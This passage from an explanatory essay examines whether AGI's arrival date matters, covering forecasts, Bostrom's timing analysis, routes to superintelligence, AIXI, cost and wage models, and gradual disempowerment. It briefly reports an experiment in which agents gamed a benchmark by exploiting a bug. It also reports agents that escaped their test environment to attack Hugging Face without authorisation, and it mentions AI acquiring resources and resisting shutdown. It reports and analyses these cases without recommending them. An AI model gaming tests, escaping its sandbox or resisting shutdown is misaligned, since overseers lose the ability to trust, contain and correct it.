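If all four claims are true, more people should study what follows the threshold, whatever they believe about its date. This conclusion is about where to put extra effort, so forecasters can accept it and keep forecasting.

### When an uncertain date still decides the matter

Even experts can be badly wrong about when a technology will arrive. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell give a famous example in their 2016 MIT Technology Review article *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. One example can't establish how often experts make such mistakes,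 but nobody has a record of successful AGI forecasts to weigh against it.

One objection is that an uncertain forecast is still informative. Someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years should act differently from someone who gives it 60%, even if both admit it might take decades.

How much this matters depends on the choice. Suppose that in December 2026 someone considers a one-year study of the period after AGI, which would be worthless if transformative AI arrived before the study was finished. Under Ord's distribution, the chance of that is less than 10%. The AI Futures Project's forecasters use a somewhat different threshold, AI that can automate all white-collar work, and give a 35% to 65% chance of reaching it before 2028. The table compares the study's expected value with that of a project that would do some good immediately, whose value is set at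 1.

| Chance that AI comes first | If the finished study is worth 3 | If the finished study is worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| 35% | 1.95 | 0.98 |
| 65% | 1.05 | 0.53 |

A study worth three times as much as the alternative is the better choice under all three forecasts, though only barely under the third. A study worth one and a half times as much is better only if AI probably won't come first. The date therefore matters most when two projects are close in value. Nobody has counted how many real choices are that close. The claim that the date can't settle "most" choices is plausible for broad questions, such as whether anyone should study the aftermath at all, but doubtful for a researcher choosing between two good projects.

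### How the year affects the result

The year AI becomes superhuman partly determines who builds it and how well prepared governments are, as Ord's comparison of 2028 with 2035 shows. It also determines how long people remain exposed to other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delay gives researchers more time to make superintelligence safe, but that superintelligence could also reduce most other risks. Waiting for it therefore prolongs the danger from technologies such as synthetic biology.

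A simple inequality shows when waiting one year improves the chance of avoiding a catastrophe:

(1 − r) · (1 − a₁) > 1 − a₀

Here a₀ is the risk of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence now, a₁ is the risk if they build it a year later, and r is the chance that something else causes a catastrophe in the meantime. Suppose a₀ is 20% and r is 0.1%. Waiting is then worthwhile if a year of safety work reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.08 percentage points, to below 19.92%.

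The answer changes if only people alive today count. For a man of 60, r is the chance of dying from any cause within the year, which is about 1%. If a successful superintelligence could keep him alive and a failed one would kill him, a year's delay helps him only if it reduces the risk from AI by at least about 0.8 percentage points, ten times as much as before. The assumption that superintelligence could keep him alive is generous. Genewein and colleagues warn that even AI far beyond human level might not be able to cure ageing.

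Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) analyses the problem from the perspective of existing people in much more detail. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of these models, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He describes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

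The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent". He says it shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* already had a section titled "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". In a note on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also warns that he left out which date would minimise existential risk, and that his analysis alone can't determine the best date overall.

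Someone who studies the aftermath can reply that a later date is valuable mainly because of what people do with the extra time. If nobody makes AI safer during the extra year, a₁ equals a₀ and waiting only adds exposure to other risks. But this reply doesn't show that the aftermath matters more than the arrival date. Much of what reduces a₁ would have to happen before the threshold, and the arrival date determines how much time there is for it. It is easier to defend a weaker form of the premise, that two worlds could reach superhuman AI in the same year and still end up very differently.

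### Whether the aftermath is harder to predict than the date

If experts can't say when AI will surpass people, it may seem hopeless to ask what it will do next. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can answer today whether ASI could cure every kind of disease or unlock fusion power. Forecasters of AGI already get little feedback, and the problem is worse for people who study what comes after it. A predicted date can be checked when the threshold arrives or the year passes without it, but a theory about how a superintelligence would behave may not get a real test until it is too late to correct the theory.

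Bostrom thought his own book was "likely to be seriously wrong and misleading", but he believed the alternatives were substantially worse, including the usual one of ignoring superintelligence for now.

We can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't guess the grandmaster's moves, but can be fairly sure who will win. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that "the very long-term future of humanity may be relatively easy to predict". This could be true if only a few outcomes are stable. Extinction is permanent, for instance, but one company's lead over another usually isn't.

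The most certain predictions tend to be the least useful. Genewein and colleagues are confident that ASI won't play provably perfect chess, because that would mean searching more possible games than any computer could. Yet ordinary chess programs already beat every human without coming close to perfection. The theoretical limit is therefore almost no help in predicting what an ASI could do in practice, and the researchers recommend putting experiments first.

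In one experiment, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. An agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Several agents then objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The experimenters think the group could have contained the cheating if the objectors had been able to punish it.

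The agents in these experiments are far below superintelligence, and ASI might behave differently. But the experiments give researchers some feedback, and their results don't depend on when ASI arrives. They suggest that researchers can work out some of what follows, though they may not be able to work out the parts that matter most.

### Whether the work can wait

Russell uses an analogy, retold in TIME, to explain why preparation should start before the date is certain. An alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receives an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

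He and Dafoe made a similar point in a 2016 reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had asked other researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years. Etzioni called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat. But Russell had given that answer himself, and he was worried. He and Dafoe pointed out that nobody would ignore the risks of climate change because they were more than 25 years away. Ten years have passed since then, and the 2042 date from AI Impacts' latest survey is only a year after Etzioni's 25-year period ends.

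Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* with a fable about the same mistake. A flock of sparrows wants an owl to help build nests, so most of them fly off to find an egg before any of them knows how to tame an owl. Two or three stay behind to work on taming, and find it extremely difficult without an owl to practise on.

Their difficulty is also the best argument against starting too early, because researchers who have never seen the technology may prepare for the wrong one. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked when people modelled AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. Chalmers's first argument that human-level AI would come was that people would eventually be able to emulate a human brain, and Bostrom also gave brain emulation a lot of attention. But today's leading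 systems are language models, which first learn by predicting text.

Some of the early work has held up better than this suggests. Genewein and colleagues still use an idea that Stephen Omohundro described in 2008 and Bostrom developed in 2012: an AI pursuing almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it achieve the goal. The early remedies have held up less well. In 2015 and 2016 researchers proposed ways to make an agent accept correction or interruption. These work in theory, but nobody has turned them into practical guarantees for the most advanced models.

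It might therefore make sense to wait to work on solutions until AI more closely resembles the first superhuman systems. Amodei gave a similar reason for doubting early proposals to pause AI. But waiting works only if there is enough time between the first informative systems and the first dangerous ones. If the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, most of that time is gone. If Ord's date of 2038 is closer, researchers have about a decade and AI models they can study. Either way, the case for working on solutions now is stronger than it was in 2014 because, according to Genewein and colleagues, researchers have a clearer idea than ever of what human-level AI might look like.

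The claim that too few people do this work is less convincing than it was. In 2010 Chalmers complained that academics had mostly left the subject to internet forums, popular books and workshops. Two years later he replied to 26 contributions to a symposium on his article, and now Google DeepMind researchers write about what happens after AGI. Those researchers still think the likely effects on economics, politics and education are poorly understood.

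### The objection that there is no threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", reject the argument's assumption that some level of ability will suddenly transform the world. They explain why in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2025. If they are right, it makes little sense to study what happens after such a threshold, because there is no clear before and after.

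They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and it affected the war almost immediately. But people can't agree on whether a given system qualifies as AGI, and its economic effects depend on products, training, laws and reorganised workplaces, which take decades. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. The Industrial Revolution was so important because that growth continued for decades.

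Narayanan also argues that AI will have to learn many jobs inside real organisations, which limits how quickly it can spread. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra asks whether AI could instead learn general skills in areas where data is easy to collect and apply them elsewhere. Much of their disagreement depends on how well skills transfer, and the evidence on that is mixed so far. Models trained heavily on mathematics and programming have become useful for many other tasks, but they fell short on the work of Epoch AI's staff.

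Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's ability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. A company can build a very capable model and still refuse to let it act without supervision, and they expect businesses to have strong reasons to refuse. The attack on Hugging Face poses a problem for this view, since nobody had authorised OpenAI's agents to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI secured its test environment badly and that regulation can require better safeguards. That answer depends on safeguards improving at least as fast as the models' ability to escape them.

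They think bottlenecks will probably keep AI from speeding up its own development without limit, but they admit that they could be wrong and that the effects might then be sudden. They therefore want early warnings of recursive self-improvement. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is one such warning, although it is far from unlimited.

Someone who wants to study the aftermath can drop the term AGI and keep most of the argument. Toner (2026) advises anyone who expects a sudden change to name the specific milestone that will cause it and explain why. One milestone she suggests is fully automated AI research, because it might start an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that fully automated AI research and AGI could each arrive without the other.

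Genewein and colleagues also doubt that the arrival of AGI will bring one great change. They think society might face a series of transformations as AI produces breakthroughs in one field after another. Some could happen even if AI never became more capable than it is now. If the cost of running a given AI system keeps falling fourfold a year, a task that takes $1 billion of computing today will cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest companies can afford now, and no one could point to a threshold that caused the change.

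This brings the DeepMind researchers closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two groups still disagree about pace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect changes to spread slowly enough for people and institutions to adapt, while Genewein and colleagues think progress might accelerate and leave little time between one transformation and the next. If the changes come as a series, researchers would need to study several stages and their order, rather than a single aftermath. This would hardly affect the premise that AI's long-term effects depend on what people do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor insist on that premise themselves, and they consider the date on which a company announces AGI irrelevant to policy.

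Without a threshold, the pace of change matters more than the year. In *When Is "Soon"?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson noticed a related problem with Chalmers's argument. Chalmers seemed to be inspired by scenarios of a sudden explosion, but he discussed only the implications of seeing AI++, or AI far more capable than humans, within centuries. Such AI would be no great surprise after several centuries of ordinary technological progress, and each generation would have time to adjust. An intelligence explosion is alarming because the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence is short, so a researcher can leave out the starting year but needs to include that interval.

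### An unknowable date can still be important

Some people who worry about superintelligence go further and call timelines a distraction. They think it makes no difference whether ASI arrives in 5 years or 20, so long as it arrives within our lifetimes, because nobody knows how to make it safe and researchers can start on the problem today. But the date being unknown doesn't imply that it is unimportant.

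People don't know when they will die, but the date greatly affects how much money they need for retirement, so they insure themselves against living longer than expected by buying pensions that pay out for life. In the same way, uncertainty about when superhuman AI will arrive is a reason to hedge and to pay for better forecasts only if the date matters.

The difference between 5 years and 20 matters in practice. If safety researchers had only 5 years, they would have to concentrate on systems much like today's, while 20 would give them time to train a new generation of researchers and test several approaches. Some people even hope to increase human intelligence first and have the enhanced people solve the problem. Delay also has a downside, because more than a million people die every week and superintelligence might have saved some of them. The argument about lifetimes is a good reason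 to take ASI seriously, but it doesn't help much in deciding which work to do first.

Chalmers, Bostrom, and Genewein and colleagues avoid this mistake. None of them needs to claim that 2027 and 2100 call for the same response.

Genewein and colleagues want people to prepare regardless of when AI matches human intelligence, but their case for starting now still depends on a rough assumption about the date. Much of the urgency comes from their belief that ASI could plausibly arrive within a decade or two. Someone who was sure it was three centuries away could reasonably leave most of the work to later generations, who would know far more about the technology.

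## What can be said about the period after human-level AI

Some conclusions about the period after human-level AI hold whether it begins in 2028 or 2060. Others look just as general but rely on growth rates from the 2020s, which may not last until 2060. The technical account by Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind contains both kinds.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

An AI system is a program, and most of its advantages over a brain follow from that. Genewein and colleagues list six that increase as computers improve:

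- Faster input and output. Today's language models can take in several books within seconds.
- Faster thinking, because a computer can run each step more quickly or run more steps in parallel.
- A larger working memory and better memorisation.
- The ability to move to another computer, perhaps even while running.
- Exact copying, including everything the system has learned, so operators can start, pause and back up copies as they need them.
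- Shared experience. Identical copies can even pool the raw adjustments through which they learn.

The ability to copy AI researchers could have a large effect on research. Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Each new human researcher takes years to train. A company with a capable AI researcher could probably run 20 times as many copies of it within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. The copies would still have to wait for the results of their experiments.

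Digital minds have disadvantages too. Analogue computing could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, general ideas about the world because they can communicate only slowly, and that machines with fast connections may never need to form such ideas. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human ideas, but it is unclear whether that is enough to make up for this.

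These advantages exist whenever human-level AI arrives, but their size depends on the date. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, a dollar will buy about 1,000 times as much in 2045 as in 2028. Companies that reached human-level AI in 2045 could run far more copies from the start than companies that reached it in 2028, unless it came later because it needed that much more computing power.

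### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI. Developers can follow several at once, and progress on one may speed up the others.

The most familiar route is scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power. One argument for scaling is that intelligence is a kind of search. A learner searches through possible explanations and a planner through possible futures, so more computing power should produce more intelligence. But blind search fails even at chess, where strong programs examine only promising moves. The assumptions that narrow a search can also limit what extra computing power achieves.

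A paradigm shift could remove such limits. Today's models learn during training and then mostly stay fixed. Researchers are trying to add continual learning, longer memory and better decision-making, but Genewein and colleagues regard these as extensions of the current approach. A paradigm shift would instead be something like a new design or brain-like hardware. It might greatly reduce the data or energy that AI needs, but forecasters can't extrapolate from breakthroughs that haven't happened.

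Groups of AI agents might become superintelligent even if no single agent ever became much more capable than a person, just as research institutes solve problems that no individual could. A human chief executive can't talk to every employee, so companies need layers of managers, but an AI executive might need far fewer. So far, groups of agents have gained mostly from working in parallel, because most of their members are copies of the same general model and specialise only superficially. It is unclear which problems larger groups would solve better, though tasks in which every step depends on the one before would probably benefit least.

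Recursive improvement is the feedback loop from AI to AI research. Genewein and colleagues compare its three forms to human evolution:

- **Genetic:** AI improves the code, design or chips of later AI.
- **Cultural:** AI produces proofs, tools and data that later AI can use. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became superhuman by learning from games against itself, without any change to its basic design.
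- **Cooperative:** Agents specialise and become more efficient, and the savings pay for more agents and further specialisation. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm his own food, even with every physics book available.

Human genes change slowly, so people have recently become more capable mainly through culture and cooperation. AI developers can change a system's code, its equivalent of genes, within hours.

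### What could block the routes

Genewein and colleagues identify seven possible obstacles. They don't know which would stop progress for years and which would merely slow it.

| Obstacle | Where it matters most | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Scaling | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Too little money, energy or hardware | Scaling and groups of agents | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
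| Limits of today's neural networks | Scaling | Extensions or a new paradigm |
| Research becomes harder | New paradigms and recursive improvement | More and better artificial researchers |
| AI can't form genuinely new concepts | Scaling | Learning directly from the physical world |
| No good tests of superhuman ability | Scaling and recursive improvement | AI that helps to write and mark tests |
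| A deliberate slowdown | All four | Competition between companies and countries |

Some of these obstacles may be easier to overcome than they look. Researchers expect high-quality human text to run out later this decade, and models can deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output. AlphaZero trained on its own games without this problem because it could use the rules to determine which moves had led to a win. The same approach could work wherever a computer can tell good output from bad.

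Testing is a more serious problem, because people may be unable to recognise good output once AI surpasses them. Agents under strong pressure to score well also find flaws in tests. An AI that improved itself according to a faulty test could become better at exploiting the test without becoming more intelligent, or could start behaving dangerously.

The claim that AI can't form new concepts comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind researchers. As a thought experiment, suppose someone trained a modern model on as much text as today's models receive, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model would work out general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. This argument is more convincing for AI that learns only from text than for AI that can run its own experiments, although the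 latter could learn about nature only as fast as those experiments allowed.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026), a position paper that discusses the same four routes, says that success also depends on where agents train and work. It argues for deterministic environments, in which the same action always has the same result.

The four routes would exist whenever AGI arrived, but their relative importance would depend on the date. If companies had already reached the limits of chip and power supply by then, scaling could contribute little afterwards.

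The time between AGI and ASI may also depend on when AGI arrives. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures progress from a starting point towards a limit, placing AGI halfway and ASI at 80%. Progress slows near the limit, so without self-improvement, ASI takes four times as long to reach as AGI. Counting from 2026, AGI in 2050 would mean ASI in 2122, 72 years later, while AGI in 2030 would mean ASI in 2042, 12 years later. Self-improvement could shorten the interval further. These dates are only illustrations, because the factor of four depends on where the model places the two thresholds. But a late AGI might also mean slow progress after it, because whatever holds AI back before AGI may continue to hold it back afterwards.

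### The theoretical ceiling

Universal AI is the mathematical theory of AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. AIXI works as follows:

1. AIXI considers every program that might be producing what it observes.
2. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length.
3. After each observation, it reduces the weight of programs that predicted badly.
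4. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over the programs according to their weights.

AIXI needs no separate rule that tells it to explore. It gathers information when it expects the information to bring more reward later.

The first three steps make AIXI a very efficient learner. Suppose it makes yes-or-no predictions about a world without randomness and always picks the answer with more weight behind it. Whenever AIXI is wrong, programs with at least half the remaining weight were wrong too, and their weight falls to zero. The true program is never wrong, so it keeps its starting weight, which is 2^(−K) if the program is K bits long. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below the true program's weight, so it can halve at most K times, and AIXI can make at most K mistakes. In a world that a 1,000-bit program describes, it would be wrong at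 most 1,000 times, however long it kept predicting.

Simple approximations to AIXI need rapidly increasing computing power for each equal gain in intelligence. In the original theory, AIXI also can't consider a world that contains itself, because it considers only computable worlds and isn't computable. Researchers have recently extended the theory to agents that are part of their environment and meet others like themselves.

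Genewein and colleagues argue that training current AI models to predict an enormous variety of text roughly approximates how AIXI predicts, and that developers could add planning to turn the predictor into a general agent. They consider this some reason to think today's methods could lead to ASI without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier, but they call the argument incomplete. It also doesn't show how much computing power a practical version would need.

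Other limits apply to any intelligence, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information. Some questions have no computable answer. Experiments also take time. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a more intelligent researcher can't finish it in one, but might find another way to answer the question.

### The falling cost of a fixed task

Genewein and colleagues' $1 billion task, whose computing cost falls fourfold each year, follows a simple formula:

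cost after t years = starting cost / 4^t

Each year, hardware improves 1.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient at running existing abilities. Multiplying the two gives 4.5, which the researchers round down to get the factor of four.

| What continues to improve | Yearly fall in cost | Cost after six years | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.5-fold | $88 million | $17 million |
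| Algorithms only | 3-fold | $1.4 million | $17,000 |
| Both, rounded down | 4-fold | $244,000 | $954 |

The result depends mainly on algorithms. If they stopped improving today, the task would still cost millions in 2036. The prices customers pay have recently fallen faster than even the fourfold rate, by 5- to 10-fold a year in one study and 13-fold in another. But prices can fall because companies accept lower profits, which companies can't keep doing for ten years.

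The example also assumes that computing makes up nearly all of the task's cost. If the task includes $100 million of laboratory work, it will never cost less than $100 million unless that work gets cheaper too. Old abilities may also lose much of their value when better ones appear. A company defending its network in 2036 will need AI that can match its attackers' AI, and that may remain expensive. AI companies may use much of the extra computing power for AI research, which would leave less for customers.

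Genewein and colleagues still think today's AI abilities are likely to become a cheap commodity, a change they call cognitive industrialisation. In one recent project, AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. If such a project cost $1 million today, it would cost $244 in six years, which attackers could afford as easily as people protecting their computers.

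This conclusion doesn't depend on the date of AGI, but the dollar amounts depend on today's costs and on recent trends continuing for six to ten years. If the trends lasted only five years, the $1 billion task would still cost nearly $1 million.

### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse ask what would happen if AI compressed a hundred years of technological progress into ten. They imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening by 1935. In this scenario, the United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. After the real crisis, his brother Robert wrote that they would have taken a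 much riskier course if they'd had only 24 hours to decide.

If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But people can't think or negotiate ten times as fast, and many institutions have fixed schedules. The American drug regulator, for instance, must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance, a rule that may have delayed the first Covid vaccine. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare rapid technological progress to a century in which change came at the usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

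MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could cause such an acceleration because its total research effort is growing quickly. AI models become about ten times as efficient to run each year, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Companies could therefore run 25 times as many equally capable copies each year. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, and they calculate that AI's effort is growing about 600 times as fast.

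The figure of 600 comes from dividing the yearly growth of AI research effort, 2,400%, by that of human research effort, 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio. AI effort doubles in under three months and human effort in about 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as often. Even by this measure, once AI did as much research as people, human effort would soon be a small part of the total.

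However, progress doesn't increase in proportion to effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments to speed up less. New ideas also become harder to find. A century of progress in a decade would therefore require AI to add enough effort to overcome both problems in many fields, and nobody has observed this yet.

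This forecast also depends on when human-level AI arrives. The 25-fold rate was an estimate for early 2025, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the largest training runs to reach power and other limits within about a decade. Even with those limits, and without a feedback loop, they estimate that AI's research effort could grow at least 12-fold a year over the decade. But if AI didn't match human researchers until 2045, growth might have slowed much further by then. Better hardware alone, improving 1.5-fold a year, would still double AI's research effort every 20 months. A later date would therefore mean slower growth in that effort, but the larger stock of computers by then would make the change more abrupt.

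MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would still face major problems even if they could control superintelligent AI. Its owners might use it to seize power, countries might race to claim resources in space, and people would have to decide what rights digital minds should have. A well-behaved superintelligence could help with many of these problems, but some would arise before it existed. Rival groups might also find it easier to agree to share power before then, while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

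### Wages when machines can do all the work

Superintelligence could make an economy much richer and still leave most people with a tiny share of its income. The economist Pascual Restrepo reached this result in 2025 with a model in which machines can do every task that growth depends on. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains, human labour and computing power then add to each other instead of each needing the other. In simplified form:

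output = v · (Q + c · L)

Q is the total amount of computing power, and v is what one unit of it produces. L is the number of workers, and c is the amount of computing power that could do one worker's job. An employer won't pay a worker more than that computing power would produce, so the wage is v · c. Labour's share of income is:

c · L / (Q + c · L)

If computing power and labour contribute equally at first, labour receives 50% of income. After computing power grows 100-fold, labour receives about 1%, although wages haven't fallen. In Restrepo's full model, total wages are at least as high as they were before AGI.

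Wages can stay steady while the cost of AI falls fourfold every year, even though that fall might seem to make workers cheaper to replace. When better algorithms reduce c, each unit of computing power also produces more, so v rises. Wages can then buy as many of the things AI makes as before. Workers could still become poorer if AI doesn't make rent cheaper, for example because land remains scarce.

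Nearly all the income would go to whoever owned the computing power. People who owned none would depend on transfers paid for by taxes. Paying each of the world's 8 billion people $10,000 a year would cost $80 trillion, roughly two-thirds of what the world now produces annually. If output grew tenfold, the same payments would take about 7% of it, but governments would still have to collect the money and distribute it across borders.

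Restrepo's result changes if one essential kind of physical work still needs people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes output with the Cobb-Douglas formula:

Y = A · X_c^(1−β) · X_p^β

X_c is cognitive work, X_p is physical work, and A measures productivity. Machines can expand X_c without limit, but X_p can grow no faster than the number of workers. Under perfect competition, labour's share of income then approaches β instead of zero. If β is 0.3, workers receive 30% however much computing power there is. Physical work also limits growth, since a thousandfold increase in cognitive work alone raises output only 126-fold. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a related conclusion in their 2026 model, where automation causes explosive growth only if it removes every such weak link.

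Workers would keep this protection only until robots could do the remaining work. Cognitive AI might arrive long before such robots, or it might help design them within a few years. The length of that gap matters more to workers than the year cognitive AI arrives.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* raises the separate objection that people may not be able to check everything AI produces. Unchecked work could look useful while damaging the companies that relied on it, so output wouldn't rise in line with computing power. People who are good at checking AI's work might remain valuable for a long time. The objection is strongest for work whose results take years to appear and much weaker for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify.

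### Losing influence without a takeover

If people's share of income falls, they could also lose political power. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need employees and customers. This gives ordinary people some influence even where they can't vote. Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose this influence bit by bit as AI replaces them.

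People could gradually lose control of their institutions even if no AI is hostile and no single breakthrough causes it. A company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors have done so, and a government might let AI draft its policies because the drafts are better. Each decision could be sensible for whoever made it, but eventually institutions might no longer need people or serve their interests, and people might no longer have the power to change them. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing this would require much more research, comprehensive regulation, international coordination and major social reforms.

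People don't always lose their influence when they stop working. Retired people keep theirs because they vote and own property, and in many countries they are politically powerful. But their societies still depend on other people's work. We don't know whether votes and property rights would be enough to preserve people's influence if nobody's work were needed.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) instead criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose control. AI development depends on functioning markets, power grids and governments, so it might slow if these deteriorated badly. The objection is weaker if these systems keep working efficiently but stop serving people.

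Gradual disempowerment could begin before AGI, so the date of AGI matters less than how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence. If that took months, a sudden crisis might come before people had gradually lost influence over their institutions. If it took decades, they could lose much more influence, but they would also have longer to notice and respond.

### What the post-AGI workshops concluded

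Researchers have held a series of workshops on whether any good arrangement could last after AGI. The computer scientist David Duvenaud organised the first, in July 2025, with Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit (Schaeffer 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). In the opening talk, Joe Carlsmith asked whether good people or AIs could compete with "locusts", which would use every available resource to multiply as fast as possible. Anyone who cares about other things is at a disadvantage. For example, according to Schaeffer's notes, making AI safe may take extra time and money, and moral rules forbid some profitable actions.

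The speakers disagreed about whether competition would force governments to neglect their citizens. Drawing on work with Allan Dafoe, Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition has sometimes had this effect. Liam Patell replied with a game theory model in which two competing states can both keep looking after their people. The United States and China might fit that model, but only if no other country or company became a serious competitor.

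Duvenaud says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that no one has yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". In *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, he describes the best existing plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". One weakness of that plan is that, in Restrepo's model, property rights would do little for people who owned no computing power.

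This was one organiser's judgment, and he added that it wasn't obvious that humanity was doomed. He also wished the organisers had asked speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future, so the lack of a plausible path may partly reflect what the speakers were asked to present. He had hoped the event would show that there was no plan, but worried it would suggest that experts had the situation under control.

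The organisers held a second workshop in San Diego that December. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* describes it as an attempt to make sense of the world after AGI. Participants still had no good answer to how that world could be pleasant for people, but they had begun to agree on some ways to approach the question. The programme for the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026, again included the question of whether human values that don't help in competition could survive. Not everyone was so pessimistic. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists Paul Christiano as a speaker on "A typical, reasonably-good future".

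### Which results depend on the date

| Result | Does it depend on the date? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can copy AI systems exactly, and copies can share what they learn | No | This is true of any program |
| No agent can have a higher average score than AIXI | No | It is a mathematical result about one definition of intelligence |
| Labour's share of income approaches zero if machines can do all essential work | No | It follows from Restrepo's assumptions, whatever the year |
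| Labour keeps a share of income if essential physical work still needs people | No | It follows from the Cobb-Douglas formula for as long as the condition holds |
| A $1 billion task costs under $1,000 after ten years | Yes | Recent trends would have to last until 2036 |
| AI's research effort grows 25-fold a year once it matches human effort | Yes | Growth may slow before AI reaches that level |
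| Companies can run enormous numbers of copies when AGI arrives | Yes | The number depends on how much computing power exists by then |
| One of the four routes leads from AGI to ASI | Conjecture | Nobody knows how serious the obstacles are |
| AI trained on human ideas can't form new concepts | Conjecture | The main support is a thought experiment |
| AI compresses a century of progress into a decade | Conjecture | Research may not speed up as much as AI's effort grows |
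| People gradually lose influence over institutions | Conjecture | No society has yet stopped needing human work |
| No plausible path after AGI respects human interests | Conjecture | Duvenaud said only that nobody had proposed one |
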